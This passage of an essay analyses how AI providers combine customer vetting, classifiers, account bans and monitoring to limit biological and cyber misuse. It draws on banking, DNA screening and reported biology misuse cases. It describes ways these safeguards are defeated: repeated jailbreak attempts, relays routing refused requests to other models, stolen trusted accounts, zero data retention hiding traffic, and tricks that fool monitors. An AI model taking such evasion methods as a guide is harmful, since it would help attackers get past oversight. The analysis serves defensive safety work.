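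AI companies probably have less of this conflict of interest. Someone who wants help with a weapon may pay $20 a month, while a single disaster could take the company's best model off the market. The conflict is greater when the customer is a relay that buys millions of answers. The most capable closed models also come from only a few companies, which should be easier to supervise than thousands of banks, money transfer firms and casinos.

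### Who needs access

Nearly everyone needs a bank account, so a bank's mistake can do a lot of damage. Maryland Today's *Banks' Efforts to Curb Money Laundering Fail Abysmally, Says UMD Criminologist* describes Alida, a retiree whose bank closed her account after a suspicious $10,000 deposit. She was a victim of identity theft. She couldn't receive her social security payments, no other bank in Maryland would take her, and she borrowed from her daughters for a month. She needed a lawyer and 16 months to clear her name with the bank and two agencies that track fraud.

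Very few people need a model that will help with dangerous virology. A scientist who is wrongly refused one may lose months of work, which is serious, but can still use an ordinary model and doesn't lose the means to buy groceries, as someone wrongly denied a bank account might.

A small group also costs much less to check thoroughly. Ten hours of vetting for each of 5,000 laboratories would take 50,000 hours, or about 30 people working for a year. The same vetting for 10 million customers would take nearly 60,000 people. Banks can't afford to vet everyone this thoroughly, so most customers get a quick check that a patient criminal can pass.

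This is the strongest reason to expect more from account checks in AI than in banking, and it applies best to biology. In cybersecurity, millions of programmers need to find and fix flaws, and only the most offensive capabilities have a small group of legitimate users.

The advantage would disappear if the list of restricted capabilities kept growing. Congress set the $10,000 threshold for banks' cash reports in 1970 and has never raised it, so inflation has brought far more ordinary transactions under the rule. An AI company that restricts whatever its best model could do last year may similarly end up vetting people for help they could get from any open model.

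### DNA orders and dangerous pathogens

If account checks work best for small groups with specialised needs, the rules for biological materials should be a better guide than banking. Companies that make synthetic DNA to order face almost the same problem as AI providers, because a vaccine laboratory and an attacker might order the same sequence. The 2024 US screening framework addresses this with both kinds of safeguard. According to Feldman and colleagues, it calls for DNA companies to check orders against databases of worrying sequences and to verify each customer's identity.

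The two checks work well together because a worrying sequence gives the company a reason to ask about the customer, and the customer's work may explain the sequence. The company also has time to ask, because it has to make and ship the DNA. If it stops a harmless order by mistake, a quick phone call may limit the delay to a day or two. A chatbot usually has to answer within seconds, so it refuses a harmless request that is flagged by mistake.

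Some AI tools could use a similar delay. Feldman and colleagues suggest that providers of protein design tools hold back suspicious designs until a person has reviewed them. The user needs a laboratory to test the design anyway, so a day's wait should do little harm. The same wait would frustrate a programmer fixing a security flaw.

DNA screening also gives biology a second checkpoint that cyberattacks don't have, because someone has to make a pathogen from a design before it can infect anyone. But the checkpoint's effectiveness depends on how many DNA companies it covers, and one country's rules don't bind companies in another. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for mandatory screening, data sharing between DNA companies and enforcement through research funding. Officials evidently thought existing arrangements were too weak, which is a warning for AI companies that rely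 on voluntary vetting.

The Federal Select Agent Program, which controls access to dangerous pathogens and toxins in the United States, is much stricter. Federal law lists the materials and bars certain people from having them. A laboratory must register, appoint a responsible official and control access from day to day. The Department of Justice runs a security risk assessment on each person, and the laboratory then decides whether to grant access.

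AI providers could adopt this division of labour. The government can check criminal and security records that a company can't see, and the laboratory knows who is working on what, so neither has to judge someone from a passport and a few prompts. Anthropic's joint reviews with the government for its highest cyber tier are a step in this direction. The Select Agent Program also publishes an annual report and a summary of how it processes inspection reports, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic haven't said how many customers are in their biology programmes.

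Strict vetting can still fail against an insider. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at a US Army biodefence laboratory, sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. Ivins died in 2008 before any trial, and some scientists doubt the conclusion. If the FBI was right, the attacker was the kind of expert a vetting programme would approve, and he kept working at the laboratory for years after Congress tightened the rules.

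A laboratory can lock its freezers, count its vials and take away a scientist's key, but an AI provider that closes a scientist's account cannot take back the answers the model has already given.

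## How the two layers work together and fail together

A provider can't take back an answer, so it has to decide beforehand whether to give one, based on what it knows about the request and the person asking. Each layer can make the other more useful. Checking customers lets the provider safely answer more requests, and banning attackers limits how often they can try to get past the model's refusals. But some failures, such as the theft of a trusted account, weaken both layers at once.

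### What a check adds to a classifier

The share of a request's senders who mean harm depends on how common malicious users are, and on how much likelier they are than honest users to send that request. A provider should block the request when

(odds that the user is malicious) × (how much likelier the request is from a malicious user) > (cost of a wrongful block) ÷ (cost of a miss)

A miss means giving a dangerous answer to a malicious user. The left side is the odds that this request comes from someone malicious, and the right side is the odds at which blocking and answering do equal harm on average.

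Passing an identity or credentials check lowers the odds that a user is malicious. It divides them by

P(pass | honest) ÷ P(pass | malicious)

which is the share of honest applicants who pass, divided by the share of malicious applicants who pass.

Suppose there is one malicious user for every 10,000 honest ones, and failing to block a malicious user does 100,000 times as much harm as blocking an honest one. Suppose also that a malicious user is five times as likely as an honest one to ask a certain question about a virus. The table shows what the provider should do with no check, a strict check and a weak check.

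| Share who pass the check | Odds that the user is malicious | Block if a malicious user is more than this many times as likely to ask | The virus question |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 1 to 10,000 | 0.1 | Blocked |
| 90% of honest and 0.9% of malicious applicants | 1 to 1,000,000 | 10 | Answered |
| 90% of honest and 45% of malicious applicants | 1 to 20,000 | 0.2 | Blocked |

A provider can justify a threshold 100 times looser with the strict check, but only twice as loose with the weak one. Both checks pass the same share of honest people, so the provider can't judge its vetting by how easily honest customers get through.

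The share of malicious applicants who pass is hard to measure because the provider doesn't know which of its approved users are malicious. The provider could pay testers to apply under false pretences, much as Findley and colleagues did with company-formation agents. Those agents treated corrupt-looking and ordinary customers almost alike. If the provider's check did the same with malicious and legitimate applicants, it would not justify loosening the model-level safeguards for approved users.

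The table also assumes that, among people who want the restricted answers, honest and malicious ones are equally likely to apply, but honest scientists may decide the answers aren't worth the paperwork. If malicious people were ten times as likely to apply, the strict check would justify a threshold only ten times looser. With the weak check, approved users would be about five times as likely to be malicious as they would be with no programme, so the provider should filter them more strictly than before. Requiring a passport may have the opposite effect by deterring people who fear being traced.

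OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how a company applies this idea. When a user asked for code to demonstrate a published software flaw, the standard GPT-5.5 refused. The same model wrote the code for a user with trusted access, but refused to run it against a live system. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which required stronger verification, wrote the code and ran it against a live system. OpenAI says approved defenders get "lower classifier-based refusals", but it still blocks requests to steal passwords or deploy malware. These blocks fit the rule, because the provider in the example should block a request even after the strict check if a malicious user is 1,000 times as likely as an honest one to make it.

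### Requiring credentials for each topic

Evžen Wybitul proposes a system based on this principle in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*. Experts would sort sensitive knowledge into categories and choose a credential for each. The model would refuse questions in a category unless the user held the credential. In Wybitul's example, anyone could ask about basic biology, gene-editing protocols would require an ID check, and details of viral surface proteins would require a biosafety certificate.

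Wybitul first considers questions that models already refuse. If a provider asks for credentials only on those questions, honest users can only gain, since they can either accept the refusal as before or get verified. Wybitul argues that this need not reduce safety if the checks deter nearly all attackers. That condition is demanding, because every malicious user who passes gets answers that the provider previously gave no one.

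The system could also require credentials for some questions that models now answer. This would make it harder to split a dangerous project into innocent-looking pieces, because the attacker would need a credential for the pieces too. But honest people would have to get verified for answers they now get without verification. To estimate how many requests this would affect, Wybitul searched the topics of a million Claude conversations for words related to pathogens. Only 0.85% matched, and 2.98% matched a similar search for any kind of biology. A basic ID check would cost less than $2 per user.

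That figure is an average, and the burden would fall unevenly. Most users would never notice the system, while a virologist might run into it every day. When Fable 5 launched, biologists complained loudly even though Anthropic reported that all of the model's safeguards together triggered in less than 5% of sessions. The average also leaves out companies that use Claude through its developer service, because the sample covered only free and Pro accounts.

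Some dangerous projects may not divide neatly into categories. If every piece of a project is also needed for harmless work, the provider has to ask many honest people for credentials or leave all the pieces open. Sun and colleagues ran into the same problem with cyberattacks split into pieces. Credentials would at least give honest people a way to get an answer. But Wybitul acknowledges that biosafety certificates aren't available in every country, and suggests manual approval for researchers who can't get one. Wybitul also acknowledges that linking names to sensitive questions risks surveillance and leaks.

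The system also needs a reliable way to recognise each category. An ordinary classifier could do this, but an attacker might fool it. Wybitul's more ambitious idea is to store each category's knowledge in a separate module of the model. When the virology module became active, software would check whether the account had permission to use it. An attacker who kept the module inactive to avoid the check would also lose access to the virology knowledge. The idea was theoretical when Wybitul proposed it, and it would not stop someone who had stolen a virologist's account.

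### What bans add to refusals

A refusal stops one request, but the user can try again. Suppose each attempt to jailbreak a model has a 0.1% chance of success. Someone who makes 1,000 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.999^1000). If the provider bans each account after five attempts, the same person needs 200 accounts to make 1,000 attempts.

At $100 each, those accounts would cost $20,000. If every account also had to pass the strict check in the earlier example, which only 0.9% of malicious applicants pass, the attacker would have to submit about 22,000 applications, compared with about 440 under the weak check.

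Anthropic uses similar reasoning to defend Fable 5. It thinks no provider can prevent every universal jailbreak, so it aims to make the remaining ones "sufficiently slow and costly" that it can catch them before people use them at scale. In one of Anthropic's internal tests, an automated attacker has 400 turns to complete each hacking task and can start again whenever the safeguards block it. An attacker on the real service should find it harder to keep trying that long, because each failure could draw attention to the account.

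The calculation is too optimistic in some ways. Attackers learn from their failures, so the 200th account may have a much better chance than the first. They can also practise on an open model, where nobody can ban them. Once somebody finds a reliable jailbreak, other people may be able to copy it without failing first.

The provider also has to avoid mistaking honest users for attackers. A rule that automatically banned accounts after five blocks would remove many virologists, whose ordinary work often triggers the classifier, so a person has to review each account before banning it.

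### Catching one request in a hundred

A provider that can ban people may not need refusals that always work. *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI* (2024), by Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, makes this case for biological weapons. Greenblatt and Shlegeris assume that attackers will still be able to jailbreak models. But they expect that a small group of non-experts would need hundreds or perhaps thousands of answers to build a weapon, and the provider has to catch only one of those requests.

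Under their plan, the provider would remove dangerous biology from its general model's training data and offer a separate biology model to customers who had shown a passport. The biology model might cost five times as much, partly to pay for monitoring. Several monitoring models would read its traffic. Some would see only part of a conversation, so that a trick that got past one monitor would be less likely to get past the others. Human experts would review the most suspicious requests, and the provider would ban anyone they found seeking a weapon and report them to the FBI.

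Greenblatt and Shlegeris give an example in which experts can review only the most suspicious 0.1% of requests. If the monitors have a 5% chance of sending each harmful request to the experts, an attacker who needs 100 answers has a 99.4% chance of being caught (1 − 0.95^100). False positives also do fairly little harm, because experts review flagged requests before anyone loses an account.

The chance of catching an attacker depends heavily on the number of requests. With the same monitors, it is 64% for an attacker who needs 20 answers and 23% for one who needs five. The reviewers also have to act before the attacker finishes, which could be difficult if software sends all 100 requests within an hour. Greenblatt and Shlegeris therefore suggest pausing accounts with many flagged requests until someone has reviewed them.

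The 99.4% figure also depends on each request giving the monitors an independent chance to detect the attacker. If half of all attackers used a trick that the monitors never detected, the provider would never catch that half, however many requests they sent. Greenblatt and Shlegeris acknowledge that their plan fails against someone who can consistently fool both the model and its monitors. They hope the provider will ban attackers before they can practise enough to find such a trick, and want teams of biologists and AI experts to test this before launch.

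Even a very good catch rate may not be enough if many people try. If 200 people attacked, a system that catches about 99.5% of attackers would still be expected to miss one. To handle this, Greenblatt and Shlegeris would set a limit in advance. For example, if the FBI had more than three open investigations into attempts to build biological weapons with the model, the provider would have to shut down the service or make its monitoring much more reliable.

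They would accept looser monitoring for cybercrime, where the harm builds up over many requests. They roughly estimate that each criminal request causes about $1,000 of damage, so a provider could keep the total below $100 million by letting through no more than 100,000 of them. That estimate may now understate the damage per request. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes hackers who broke into one software company and took data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers. AI agents did nearly all of the work, so a short instruction can now do far more damage than one chatbot answer could in 2024.

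In the comments on the forum version, *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AIs*, one reader argued that a model much better than human experts might give dangerous help in a handful of answers, leaving monitors few chances to catch the user. Such a model would also attract governments, which can currently hire their own experts. The reply was that a person could review every request to a narrow tool, such as one that designs viruses. That seems workable for a tool with a few hundred users, but it wouldn't work for a general model.

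Another reader imagined being a vaccine student who pays for a month of access and then gets banned by mistake. The student would switch to a company with weaker safeguards and might even pay more. A careful provider could therefore lose honest customers without making anyone safer. Wrongful bans would matter less if every provider had to meet the same standard, but people could still turn to open models, which the plan doesn't cover.

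Like Greenblatt and Shlegeris's plan, Anthropic's current system uses vetting, monitoring and bans, but Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model. Fable therefore also contains the knowledge that Anthropic offers to vetted Mythos users, behind a classifier. Users could get that knowledge by jailbreaking Fable, whereas the general model in Greenblatt and Shlegeris's plan would never have learned it. Their design would be safer in this respect, but it would make the general model worse at biology for everyone.

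### Five biology cases

Anthropic's September report gives the best public evidence of how the layers work together in biology. In all five of the report's cases, working scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude got around its regional blocks.

The first case began in May 2026, when the biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The project aimed to make a mosquito-borne virus spread more easily and evade the immune system. The application also said the work would take place at a military research institute, and that combination led Anthropic to investigate further.

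The investigators found a relay that served dozens of life scientists, many of them virologists linked to civilian or military institutions. Its developers knew that Claude's refusals annoyed their customers, so they built a system that sent sensitive requests to a competitor's model. Anthropic banned the accounts and worked with partners to take down the relay networks, but the operator regained access within days. Within weeks, the operator was using new accounts under new identities, and the relay's customers were still reaching Claude through other companies that had zero data retention. The virus project continued, and Claude helped edit some of its research papers and other output.

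In the second case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. The classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models block this kind of work, so the researcher did all of it on two weak models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic estimates that these models gave mostly clerical help with study design and data analysis, far less than a stronger model could have given.

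The classifier let the other three cases through. A customer of another relay had Claude Opus 5 draft a complete grant application in about an hour, for research on the virus family that includes smallpox. The project was about weakening a virus, so the classifier didn't block it, but the same knowledge could help someone preserve or strengthen a virus's defences against the immune system. In the fourth case, a researcher built a catalogue of venom molecules and software to improve them. The stated aim was to find painkillers and other medicines, but some of the molecules could paralyse people. The fifth researcher redesigned toxins for a national research programme and told Claude to keep their identities vague in progress reports.

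Anthropic says the classifier worked as designed in the venom and toxin cases. It was meant to keep novices away from known weapons capable of mass harm, and the users in these cases were experts working on new molecules with medical uses. The company concludes that providers need both filters for the most dangerous content and trusted access programmes for advanced biology. It calls such programmes "the only safe way" to offer its most advanced biological capabilities.

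### Whether the cases support using both layers

The cases are good evidence that each layer can catch what the other misses. In the first, the account layer had not detected the relay until the classifier blocked a request. In the last three, the classifier let the work continue, but account evidence gave Anthropic grounds to act. Anthropic traced the poxvirus relay's logins to infrastructure shared with accounts it had already banned, and banned the venom and toxin researchers for breaking its regional rules.

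A filter can still limit the harm after an account check fails. In the bird flu case, the researcher had got past the regional block, but the stronger models' classifiers still restricted the help available. How much this protects people depends on what other help is available. The virologists' relay could send blocked requests to another company's model, and Gounder (2026) points out in *Anthropic report* that Anthropic didn't say which model that was or whether it answered.

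There is much weaker evidence that trusted access programmes can tell dangerous researchers from legitimate ones. Gounder asked outside experts about the cases. Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, said it wasn't possible to tell whether the research had any link to a state weapons programme. He noted that the pathogens were existing public health threats and that armies also study diseases to protect their troops. Another expert, who asked not to be named, thought the cases could involve legitimate scientists getting around regional blocks to use the same tools as their American and European colleagues.

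All five would presumably have had a good chance of passing a check of scientific credentials, because they were working scientists and several had institutional or state support. Anthropic's clearest reason to exclude them was their location, which is weak evidence of what any one of them intended. Koblentz said he would want to see a researcher's publications, institution and funding, along with other evidence that the country has an active weapons programme. A trusted access programme could collect most of this, but a company would need a government's help with the evidence about a weapons programme.

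Judging people by institution would also shut out many harmless projects. Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Anthropic didn't say how many of the others worried it, so the public can't work out how many harmless projects a ban on these institutions would stop for each dangerous one.

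A broader classifier might also have blocked the last three cases. Fable 5 launched with one that blocked most biology, but applying it to every Claude model would have stopped much painkiller research too. The dual-use argument is therefore a stronger reason for trusted access than these five cases are. Vetting lets a provider serve some of the researchers whom a broad filter would block, even if it can't identify everyone who intends harm.

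### When both layers fail at once

If two safeguards fail independently, an attacker with a 1% chance of beating each one has a 1 in 10,000 chance of beating both. But a trusted access programme deliberately links the layers, because the model refuses fewer requests from accounts that pass the account check.

In OpenAI's test of advanced offensive requests, the completion rate was 1.5% with standard safeguards and 95% with Red access. Suppose 100 attackers each send 100 such requests, and one of them has stolen a Red account. At those rates, the thief would get 95 requests completed, and the other 99 would get about 149 in total. The thief wouldn't need a jailbreak, though the others could use jailbreaks to get more requests completed.

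The more accounts a provider approves, the more there are to steal. If each approved account had a 0.1% chance of being stolen in a year, a programme with 40 accounts would average one theft every 25 years, while a programme with 5,000 would average five a year. OpenAI's broader approach lets many more small security teams defend themselves, but the larger number of accounts gives OpenAI good reason to require physical security keys. Keys protect only the login, though, and monitoring is less likely to detect a thief in these programmes than elsewhere, because legitimate security testing already looks like an attack.

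Outsiders can gain access to a model even when only a few organisations are allowed to use it. Anthropic had judged Claude Mythos Preview too dangerous for a wide release, according to Axios, and gave only about 40 organisations access. Fortune (2026) then relayed a Bloomberg report that a group of outsiders had been using the model since its release. They had gained access partly because one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group reportedly hadn't used the model for cyberattacks, and Anthropic said it was investigating. A company therefore has to control what its suppliers can access as well as vet its customers.

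Providers can reduce the damage by loosening only the safeguards that would block a user's work. Anthropic planned to keep its cyber safeguards in place for members of its biology programme, so a hacker would gain little from stealing a biologist's account. OpenAI tells organisations to keep approved security work in a separate workspace from their customer products. Otherwise, a customer could reach the looser safeguards without any vetting.

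Reseller relays weaken both layers by mixing many customers' requests together under the relay operator's accounts. Account checks identify the operator rather than the customers, and model-level safeguards have no reliable way to tell which requests come from the same person. A relay can also undo much of the benefit of bans. An attacker working alone would need to buy 200 accounts to make 1,000 attempts at five per account. A relay that already has 200 accounts can spread the attempts across them and share the cost among its customers. The classifier can still block each dangerous request, as it did with the virologists' grant application, but the provider may not know whose requests to investigate next.

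With zero data retention, the classifier still works, but the provider's reviewers have no records to search for requests it missed. Greenblatt and Shlegeris's plan depends on experts reading suspicious requests, so it can't work without some record of them. The virologists' relay used a zero-retention service to hide its traffic, and Anthropic now considers data retention necessary for offering advanced biology capabilities safely.

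A provider has the most reason to keep records where it has loosened its refusals. OpenAI decides on zero retention separately, so approval for trusted access doesn't include it. Anthropic's cyber programme is weakest where members keep zero retention under existing exemptions. Someone who stole one of these accounts would face weaker refusals, and Anthropic would have no stored conversations to show what the thief had done.
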